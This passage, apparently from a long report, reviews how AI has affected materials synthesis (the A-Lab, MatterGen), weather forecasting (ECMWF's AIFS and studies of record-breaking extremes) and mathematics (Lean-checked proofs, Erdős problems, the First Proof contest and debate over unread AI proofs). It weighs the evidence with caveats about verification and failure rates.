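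So the A-Lab probably made most of its targets, if a disordered version counts, in 17 days with little human help. That is an achievement in automated synthesis, although many samples contained substantial byproducts. Most of the successes came from recipes modeled on published ones. Using failed attempts to improve the recipes added only six of the 36 successes.

The list of earlier reports also suggests that the laboratory did better with compounds that had already been made. Of the 44 targets with an earlier report, 38 were confirmed, inconclusive or finished by hand, compared with only four of the 13 without one. The recipe models had not seen those reports, so the laboratory wasn't simply copying them. A likelier reason is that a compound chemists have already made is known to be makeable, whereas a prediction may be wrong or the predicted compound may need an unusual method. Distance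 from the hull had no clear relation to success, though the targets covered only a narrow range of distances.

Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 failures, and these 11 might have succeeded with more heat, time or grinding. Three more probably failed because of errors in the calculations, so no recipe would have worked.

### When the laboratory grades its own work

The A-Lab chose its recipes, made the samples and judged the results, but both its targets and its judgments relied on the assumption that the atoms in each compound were ordered. The Materials Project lists only ordered crystals, so a disordered compound could be well known while its ordered version still counted as theoretical. The X-ray software then looked for that ordered version in the sample. More experiments of the same kind would have repeated the mistake, because no step tested whether the atoms were ordered.

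The software that fitted the patterns was also trained on only eight X-ray patterns, all of one lithium manganese oxide, and the team evaluated it on three mixtures of two other compounds. It was rewarded for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. A close match is necessary but doesn't prove that the compound is the right one. People intervened when the fit was poor, but in some cases they tried a disordered version of the target and counted a match as a success.

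In CASP, the protein-structure contest, laboratories had measured the answers before anyone made a prediction, and entrants could not see them. The A-Lab had no such independent answers, so specialists had to work them out compound by compound.

Leeman and colleagues submitted their paper 62 days after the original came out. The A-Lab could have made about 130 more compounds in that time at its reported pace. The correction took almost 26 months. These periods don't measure full-time work, but both are far longer than the 17 days of experiments. For claims of new materials, automation had moved the bottleneck from making samples to identifying them.

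Some of this checking could become faster. Cheetham and Seshadri suggest that software searching for known structures should treat very similar elements, such as zirconium and hafnium, as interchangeable. This would catch many false claims of novelty before anyone tried to make the materials. Other measurements, such as electron microscopy, can help when X-ray patterns are ambiguous, but they add time to each experiment.

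### What laboratories have made since

MatterGen, a model from Microsoft, generates crystals with a requested property instead of screening a list of stable ones. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* describes a test of MatterGen at four target levels of bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. The model generated 8,192 candidates for each level. Filters for novelty and stability reduced these to 75. Experts chose four of the 75 to make, and one synthesis succeeded.

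The product, TaCr₂O₆, was a disordered version of the ordered crystal that MatterGen had proposed. The disorder mattered less to the main claim this time, because the team was aiming for a property, a bulk modulus (stiffness under pressure) of 200 gigapascals. The team reports a measured value close to that target. MatterGen therefore got further than GNoME or the original A-Lab experiment, whose papers reported no measurement of a useful property in a newly made compound. But this was only one property, and one success in four attempts is weak evidence of how often the method works.

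Other groups have begun to use these tools. In 2025 a Singapore-led collaboration made two new oxide crystals with guidance from machine learning, according to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* reports a search with MatterGen for ferroelectrics, materials with an electric polarization that a voltage can reverse. The team had to generate and screen 12,800 structures to find promising ones. The team also warns that MatterGen is unreliable for crystals with more than 20 atoms in the repeating unit and for groups of compounds that are rare in its training data, which limits its value for finding unfamiliar materials.

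By mid-2026 the A-Lab had moved closer to testing whether its materials are useful, by measuring how well ions move through some of its samples, a property that matters for batteries. A material that conducts ions well would still have to pass tests of its voltage limits, its lifetime and the cost of making it in bulk. Scientific American reports that the lab now works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. It is also installing a furnace that will monitor reactions as they happen, which could show why a recipe fails.

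## Weather forecasting and learned simulations

Weather forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, whereas the A-Lab's team took more than two years to settle what its robots had made in 17 days. This fast feedback helps explain why forecasters adopted AI so quickly. Since February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has run a learned model alongside its physics-based one. The learned model has lower errors for most kinds of weather, although many meteorologists had doubted that a model without physical equations could compete.

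### Two ways to compute the weather

Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, divides a traditional forecast into four steps:

1. Satellites, weather stations, aircraft, ships and buoys observe the atmosphere.
2. Software combines about 60 million observations with the previous short forecast to estimate the weather everywhere, including places where nobody measured it. Meteorologists call this data assimilation, and its result an analysis.
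3. Starting from the analysis, a supercomputer solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a global grid, one short time step after another. Small errors in the starting point grow, so the center also runs 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points, known as an ensemble.
4. Weather services correct the output for known errors and send it to users.

The center's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), replaces only the third step. Most of its training data come from ERA5, an hourly estimate of the whole atmosphere from 1940 to the present, which the center made by running data assimilation on historical observations.

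AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now:

$$x_{t+6} = f(x_t,\, x_{t-6})$$

AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned forecast model, uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learned single steps from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022. The team then trained it on sequences of up to 12 steps, using ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, so that it would learn to continue from its own slightly wrong predictions. Training took about three days. A single graphics processor can produce a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes.

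This procedure doesn't enforce physical laws. An early version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, and in some places it predicted more convective rain (rain from rising warm air) than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues built limits into the model's last layer, which now sets negative rainfall to zero and computes convective rain as a fraction of the total. The limits also made the rain forecasts more accurate.

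AIFS depends on the physics-based system for the past weather data it learned from and for the starting point of every new forecast, so changes to that system can make its forecasts worse. After one upgrade altered the soil-moisture data, AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which Pinnington calls "rain pox". The model had learned to treat wet soil as a cause of rain, when it is mainly a result. The center corrected the soil data and retrained AIFS with less weight on soil moisture. Before the next upgrade, tests showed that AIFS's errors for temperature near the ground would rise by up to 20%, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), so the center retuned the model on data from the upgraded system.

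A more radical model could loosen this dependence. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that learns from past observations and forecasts from new ones without first producing an analysis. It would still need satellites and weather stations to supply those observations.

### AIFS in daily use

AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables in the medium range, up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. For rain, AIFS gains up to a day of lead time, so its five-day forecast can be about as good as the physics-based model's four-day forecast. Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated in 2015 that forecasts had been gaining about a day of lead time per decade.

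ECMWF (2025) estimates that making a forecast takes about 1,000 times less energy than before. This saving applies only to the third step. AIFS starts from the same analysis as the physics-based model, so the center still has to run data assimilation.

AIFS uses a coarser grid than the physics-based model, with points about 31 km apart instead of 9 km. It predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate the storms' strength. A coarse grid blurs the small core where the winds are strongest, and a model trained to minimize its average error tends to smooth out peaks.

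Version 2, which the center introduced in May 2026, also forecasts ocean waves and snow cover. Its wave height errors are about 10% lower than those of the upgraded physics-based model. It also represents rising and sinking air in the tropics more realistically, but ECMWF notes that this did not improve its scores. A model can therefore do well on the standard measures while getting some of the physics wrong. A prototype in ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) adds sea ice and ocean currents.

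Learned models have gained less at longer range. The center runs an open contest for forecasts three to four weeks ahead, and 42 teams had entered 74 models by the end of February 2026. The entries improved on physics-based models mainly for rain, and many of the best combined learned and physics-based methods. Beating a forecast of normal conditions for the time of year was still hard. In December the center announced its own learned model for this range, with experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

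### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model can have low average errors and still miss the rare weather that does the most damage. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on land outside Antarctica. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, roughly the period the learned models had trained on. Anything beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave or storm could break records in many neighboring cells.

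They compared the center's high-resolution physics-based forecast with GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from Fudan University, and with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Across all weather, the learned models mostly had lower errors. For record-breaking weather, the physics-based model did better at almost every forecast range, and its lead was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft limit near its past extreme.

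Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble extrapolating. They argue that a learned model interpolates between the weather patterns it trained on, while physical equations are not limited to those patterns.

But the models could also have missed records simply because each one issues a single forecast, and most were trained to minimize squared error, which favors the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 39 °C, which misses the record if the temperature reaches 42 °C, even though it is based on the correct odds. A physics-based run produces one possible outcome instead of the average, so it predicts records more often, but not always on the right days.

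Scoring forecasts only when a record occurs hides these false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of mistake in forecasts for 2022. The team includes the lead author of the records study. The paper's rates imply the following totals for every 100 heat records that occurred, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead. Aurora is a learned model from Microsoft.

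| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

The best model depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The physics-based model misses 26 fewer records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which may well be true of a deadly heatwave. After correcting for each model's tendency to predict records too often or too rarely, Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes. This doesn't fully agree with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who had also run tests that count false alarms and found that the physics-based model still did better.

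The records study left out newer learned models that produce an ensemble of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same past weather. Two studies from October 2026 found that, at least for heat, the learned ensemble models often do better than the physics-based ensemble.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two Google DeepMind ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, on heat in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the center's physics-based ensemble, and GenCast scored 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of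 the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, while 9–17% were hotter than all 64 of WeatherNext 2's forecasts.

The size of the advantage depends on which data are treated as the true weather. Those figures use the center's operational analyses. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations also favored the learned ensembles, but by less, and a comparison with ERA5 gave mixed results. The two reconstructions contain different heat records for 2022, with 622,799 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analyses, but only 317,268 in both.

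*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one, using ERA5 as the reference. All four did better on heat and cold records, but the results for wind were mixed. With the operational analyses as the reference instead, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally lost their lead at the old heat records but mostly regained it at more extreme thresholds.

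In the ERA5 data for 2022, only 28 cases broke a local heat record for the month by more than two standard deviations of that month's highest temperature across years. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts were about 18% worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. Its overall score for such extremes was still much better, because it gave a lower probability of extreme heat on the many occasions when none came. These results count against a general claim that learned models cannot predict beyond past records, but they provide little evidence about the most extreme heat.

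### Wind at weather stations

Grid averages can also hide errors at particular places. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared wind forecasts from the first version of the AIFS ensemble and the physics-based ensemble at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. The raw AIFS forecasts were about 4% worse at every range from one to 15 days. AIFS's coarser grid may explain part of this, because local hills and coastlines affect the wind.

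They then corrected both sets of forecasts statistically. The simpler of their two methods uses the last 60 days of forecasts and measurements from each station to adjust the average and spread of new forecasts. For example, if the model always predicts too much wind at a station in a sheltered valley, the method lowers the wind forecast there. After this correction, the physics-based forecasts remained clearly better only up to four days ahead and on day 15.

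The correction mattered much more than the choice of model. Both sets of forecasts initially did worse than simply using the range of wind speeds over the previous 50 days, but after correction they beat that method for more than a week ahead. Many weather services already make such corrections, so comparing raw forecasts may exaggerate the difference their users would notice. However, the corrected forecasts cover only 79 days of one autumn, and AIFS has since had a major upgrade.

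### Why weather services could move quickly

The center began public test runs of AIFS in October 2023 and put it into full service 16 months later. At four runs a day, that was enough time for roughly 2,000 forecasts, each of which could be checked against the actual weather within days. The Phase III trial of rentosertib, by comparison, will take three years to produce its main result on one drug.

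Developers also had decades of data before they started. They could train a model on ERA5 and test it on a recent year they had held back, without making any new measurements. Weather centers were already used to sharing forecasts for comparison. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes an international archive that for two decades has let researchers compare ensemble forecasts from different centers.

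AIFS takes the same analysis as the physics-based model and produces the same kind of output, so weather services could add it to their existing operations. The center kept the old model running, so nobody had to rely on the new one alone. Running both costs little extra because AIFS is so cheap to run. The center is now piloting software that lets public institutions run AI forecasts on desktop-like machines, according to *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026).

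A farmer or an electricity company can also act on a better forecast the same day, without waiting for slow experiments or trials. By contrast, a predicted protein structure is an early step toward a drug, and researchers still have to work out how to make a predicted crystal and find a use for it.

### Climate, atoms and fluids

Other sciences depend on slow simulations too, and researchers have trained models to imitate many of them. These surrogates have succeeded less consistently than weather models, partly because few have such good data or such quick feedback.

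Climate models are closely related to weather models. In 2023 Oliver Watt-Meyer and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI introduced ACE, which imitates an atmospheric model with a 100 km grid. ACE ran stably for 100 simulated years and used about 100 times less time and energy than the original. But researchers can't yet check a projection for 2080 against observations, and the historical data doesn't include a much warmer world. Google's NeuralGCM combines learned parts with physical equations, yet Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues reported in 2024 that it doesn't extrapolate to substantially different climates. Developers can train on simulations of a warmer world, but the learned model inherits the simulations' errors.

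A complicated model may not be necessary either. Björn Lütjens and colleagues tested a simple rule in which each region's climate changes in proportion to the average global temperature. On a standard benchmark, the rule beat a neural network with 100 million parameters on three of four variables, including temperature and rain.

The case for learned models of the forces between atoms is stronger. To simulate a material, chemists calculate the force on each atom, move all the atoms a tiny distance and repeat. With density functional theory, the approximation that GNoME's developers used, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take about 1,000 times as long. A learned model usually calculates the force on each atom from its neighbors alone, so the same increase makes the simulation take only about ten times as long. In 2020 Weile Jia and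 colleagues used this approach to simulate more than 100 million atoms. Chemists can also check such a model at any time by running the original calculation on a small sample.

These models have a weakness like the problem with weather records. Bowen Deng and colleagues found that three widely used models underestimated the forces on atoms far from their resting positions, because the training data mostly showed atoms near those positions. A small amount of additional data corrected much of the error. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose adding simulated extremes to the training data for weather models.

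Many of the gains reported for machine learning in fluid research come from unfair comparisons. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism*, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim (2024) reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluids and related systems. Of the 76 articles that reported beating a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. They argue that a fair test compares the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and uses an efficient numerical method for the problem.

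As a hypothetical example, suppose a learned model solves a two-dimensional flow 1,000 times faster than a conventional program on a fine grid, but is only as accurate as that program on a grid with four times the spacing in each direction. The coarser grid has one-sixteenth as many points and needs about a quarter as many time steps, so the conventional program runs about 64 times faster on it. At equal accuracy, the learned model is therefore only about 16 times faster. If the comparison used a better numerical method that was ten times faster than the conventional program, the advantage would fall to about 1.6.

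The gains in weather forecasting hold up better under this test. Some of AIFS's thousandfold energy saving comes from its coarser grid. By the same kind of estimate, running the physics-based model at 31 km instead of 9 km would cut its energy use by a factor of about 40, and AIFS would still use about 25 times less energy. But that coarser run would normally be less accurate than the 9 km forecast, while AIFS has lower errors than the 9 km forecast for most variables.

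McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers often leave failures unpublished. That is harder to do with a public daily forecast, because anyone can compare it with the weather that follows.

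## Mathematics, where proofs can be checked by machine

A mathematician who writes a proof in a formal language can often find out within minutes whether it is correct, while a weather service needs days to check a forecast. Checking the proof requires no laboratory or new data, and AI has advanced very quickly under these conditions. In July 2025 the best models did about as well as top contestants at a competition for high school students. Sixteen months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement connected to the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mathematicians now argue about what such proofs are worth if few people understand them.

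### What Lean checks

In Lean, the proof assistant that most AI developers use, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can look like this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, which is that if two natural numbers a and b are each twice some number, then so is a + b. The last three lines are the proof. The first two introduce k and m as the halves of a and b. The final line gives k + m as half of the sum and uses `omega`, a built-in routine, to check the arithmetic. If the proof had given k × m instead, `omega` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error there.

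Lean breaks each proof into elementary steps, which a small core program checks. A mathematician who trusts that program can accept a proof without reading it, provided they read the statement and its definitions and confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and contains no `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing step.

### Training on accepted proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns from Lean's verdicts. The company described the method in *Nature* in 2025:

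1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions, which yields some 80 million formal statements.
2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement step by step. After each step, Lean returns either an error or the part that still needs a proof.
3. AlphaProof searches through many possible next steps, much as a chess program searches through moves.
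4. When Lean accepts a complete proof, AlphaProof trains on it and becomes more likely to choose similar steps in future.

Mathematics with machine-checkable proofs meets all three of Hassabis's conditions for AI to help. The space of possible proofs is enormous, the objective is clear, and the supply of training data is limited mainly by computing power.

AlphaProof is rewarded only for a complete proof or disproof, so it learns nothing from a statement that it never proves or disproves. For a very hard problem, it generates many variants, some easier, and trains on those first. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, it solved three of the six problems after people translated them into Lean. It needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

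A bad translation does little harm in training. If the language model leaves out a condition, the result is a different problem, but AlphaProof can still learn from proving or disproving it. The same mistake is serious when someone claims to have solved a famous problem, because the proof is then of a different statement.

### Proofs in prose, formalized afterward

General-purpose language models usually write proofs in the mixture of words and symbols that mathematicians use. These proofs aren't guaranteed to be correct, so experts have to check them or someone has to formalize them, which today usually means asking another model to translate them into Lean. At the 2025 Olympiad, several AI models solved five of the six problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their answers in prose, and people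 graded them.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected more than a thousand of them on a website. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and a friend, Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to produce an informal argument for Problem 728. Barreto gave it to Aristotle, a Lean system from the startup Harmonic, which turned it into a formal proof. Another user of the website then had ChatGPT turn the Lean code back into prose. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the result as the first recognized case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own with no earlier solution in the literature.

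Formalizing a finished paper can take a lot of code. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized two papers on Erdős problems, using about 27,000 lines of Lean for seven theorems. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. A formalization may also cover only part of a proof. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that an AI agent, also called ProofCouncil, made progress on Erdős Problem 539. Experts checked the whole argument, but a second AI system formalized only its main ingredients.

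### First Proof

Solving a published problem is weak evidence of research ability if the model saw the solution in training. A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to avoid this problem. For the first round, in February 2026, they chose ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published. According to *First Proof* (2026), they posted the answers in encrypted form and tested only the last stage of research, after someone has found the question and the framework.

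They treated that round as an informal trial and used it to design a stricter second one. In the second round, they tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems that call publicly available models (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). For seven of the ten problems, at least one system, though not necessarily the same one each time, produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

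Experts did not always agree about these proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referees' reports to test AI graders, and includes only the proofs on which the referees agreed.

The third round, published on October 14, used ten new problems and gave each of five systems 24 hours without human help. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and the other three systems four, three and none. The scale ran from −1 to 1, and a blank answer scored zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability p of being right is worth

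$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

on average, so a system should submit only answers that are more likely right than wrong. One system, built on Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the penalty takes account of the work of reading a wrong proof. It also warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

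### From the unit-distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture of 1946. The question is how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when someone places n points on a plane. Erdős conjectured that this number, u(n), grows only slightly faster than n:

$$u(n) \le n^{1+\varepsilon}\quad\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ and all sufficiently large } n$$

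The model found arrangements that break this bound for some fixed ε. It used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. In a companion paper, nine leading mathematicians confirmed the result and streamlined the proof. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

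On August 1 OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of Astra, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. As quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI put the cost of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. This most naturally means $2,000 for all ten, or about $200 each, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean almost $2,000 per problem.

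The largest release came on October 6, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful public service. One of the largest results required more than the standard procedure. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis puts all of its nontrivial zeros on the line with real part 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width beside that line, and OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have real part above 7/8. Alpöge announced the proof of the full hypothesis on November 20 and published a formal version in Lean the same day.

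### How many attempts fail

Readers can't judge reliability much from a list of solved problems without knowing how many attempts failed, and companies rarely publish that number. Willison noted that OpenAI's August announcement left it out. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had also tried and failed to solve other problems, including some of the Millennium Prize Problems. Understanding AI, another newsletter, guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried.

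Three projects did give totals:

| Project | Problems tried | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems already in Lean | 9 solved | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems from many fields | 372 full or partial results | 9% |

The shares are not directly comparable, because the problems differed in difficulty and OpenAI included partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of its 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions make up about 6% of all the problems it tried.

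Failed searches also add to the cost of each solution. AlphaProof Nexus, the system behind DeepMind's May result, works directly in Lean. It edits marked parts of a file that hold the proof and, for some problems, the answer itself, such as whether a conjecture is true. DeepMind put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but *h1* (2026), which compares another system with AlphaProof Nexus, indicates that this figure covers only successful searches. If all 353 searches had cost $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. That may still be less than the cost of a mathematician's time.

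Another way to avoid counting only successes is to start from a list of problems that the AI companies did not choose. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked the status of the top 100. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

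djbinder also looked at whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier to find by brute search than a general proof. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release the share was 21%. The two figures aren't independent, since some of the same results are probably in both.

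The count is strong evidence that AI has sped up the solution of famous problems. It is weaker evidence about mathematics as a whole, because companies have a reason to choose widely discussed problems, and how often a problem is mentioned reflects attention more than importance. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had concluded in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated but was hard to measure.

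### The right statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches the original question. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2" when translating it into Lean, the statement becomes false, because no two primes add up to 2. Lean would then accept a short disproof that has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

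Even a low rate of such mistakes can produce a large share of the apparent successes, because the mistakes often make problems easier. Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 formal statements, ten of which are accidentally trivial. It solves all ten, along with 2.5% of the other 990, or about 25. The faulty statements are only 1% of the total but more than a quarter of those solved. People therefore need to check the statements of solved problems with particular care.

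Sometimes the original question is unclear. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős Problem 728, the wording on Bloom's website was vague, and it was uncertain what Erdős had meant. Bloom has had to work out the most sensible version of many of the problems he collected.

The risk is smallest when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. The formal statement of OpenAI's zeta result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's main library, so a specialist can check it quickly even though the paper is 199 pages long. A theorem about objects not yet in the library needs new definitions, any of which could be wrong. When Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10, 42% of the October results had complete Lean proofs, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though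 Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

### Solutions that already existed

A correct proof can also repeat a result that has already been published. On Christmas morning 2025, before their success with Problem 728, Barreto and Price announced that an AI model had solved Erdős Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Barreto said that this was the second time he had made such a mistake, and asked the website's users to search the literature more carefully.

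Lean can't catch this kind of error, because it has no record of most published mathematics. In its January project on 700 Erdős problems, Google DeepMind found new solutions to four problems and forgotten solutions to nine, so roughly two-thirds of the problems it resolved had already been solved. Finding the forgotten solutions was still useful. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes AI as a strong search engine for mathematics that can find proofs even experts didn't know about, sometimes in work that doesn't mention Erdős. One mathematician told the magazine that most Erdős problems are isolated and that solving them won't necessarily have wider implications.

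### Proofs that nobody has read

Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI has written the proof, checked it and produced the text. Bloom said that no human has read these papers or ever will. Producing one takes little effort, but an expert may need weeks to find any error in it.

A Lean proof solves the problem of trust but may be even harder to read. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge's announcement of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was four pages long, while the formal proof was an archive of 17 million lines. At one line per second, reading it would take more than six months without sleep. Other mathematicians can use the theorem immediately as an established fact, but to adapt the proof's method to another problem, they first have to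 find the ideas in it.

The mathematician Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that an impenetrable solution is barely progress. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, which has had little impact because other mathematicians have been unable to follow it. Even a correct proof would have had little impact if nobody could follow it. Cohn finds current AI models much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often full of needless calculation. People also get less credit for cleaning up a proof than for finding one, although Cohn expects this to change.

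Cohn thinks that even people who seem to need only the answer, such as engineers, need the explanation too. He argues that people who lack understanding tend to ask the wrong question, so a correct answer may not help them.

### The medalists' declaration and its critics

On September 11, 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honor, made a similar case in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Famous problems used to be a good measure because solving one required new insights, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medalists fear that companies using such problems as benchmarks will produce true-or-false verdicts faster than anyone can absorb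 them. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the declaration will not age well. Nguyen agrees that understanding is the point, but argues that what mathematicians count as understanding has always changed. They already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully.

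The best evidence against the medalists' fears is that people have built on AI solutions. Within weeks of the unit-distance result, mathematicians had substantially improved it. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to find a counterexample to the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, which says that a set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* dates the counterexample to only a week after OpenAI's announcement. The whole-number version remained open at the time.

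This example also partly supports the medalists, because the unit-distance proof got unusual attention. Nine experts explained it as soon as it appeared. If each of the 372 problems in the October release needed nine experts, there would be more than 3,300 assignments, many of them in small fields with few qualified people. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he is confident the ideas in all 372 would lead to new mathematics, some of it practical, once the relevant mathematicians understood them, though he knew of no immediate practical uses.

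Aaronson also mentions the alternative of leaving AI to understand and apply the results. There are early signs that models can build on one another's results. Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta result, and a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new theorems from the same release. An error in either theorem could undermine that proof, so formal checking becomes more valuable as chains of dependent proofs grow longer.

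## Whether AI has raised the output of whole fields and firms

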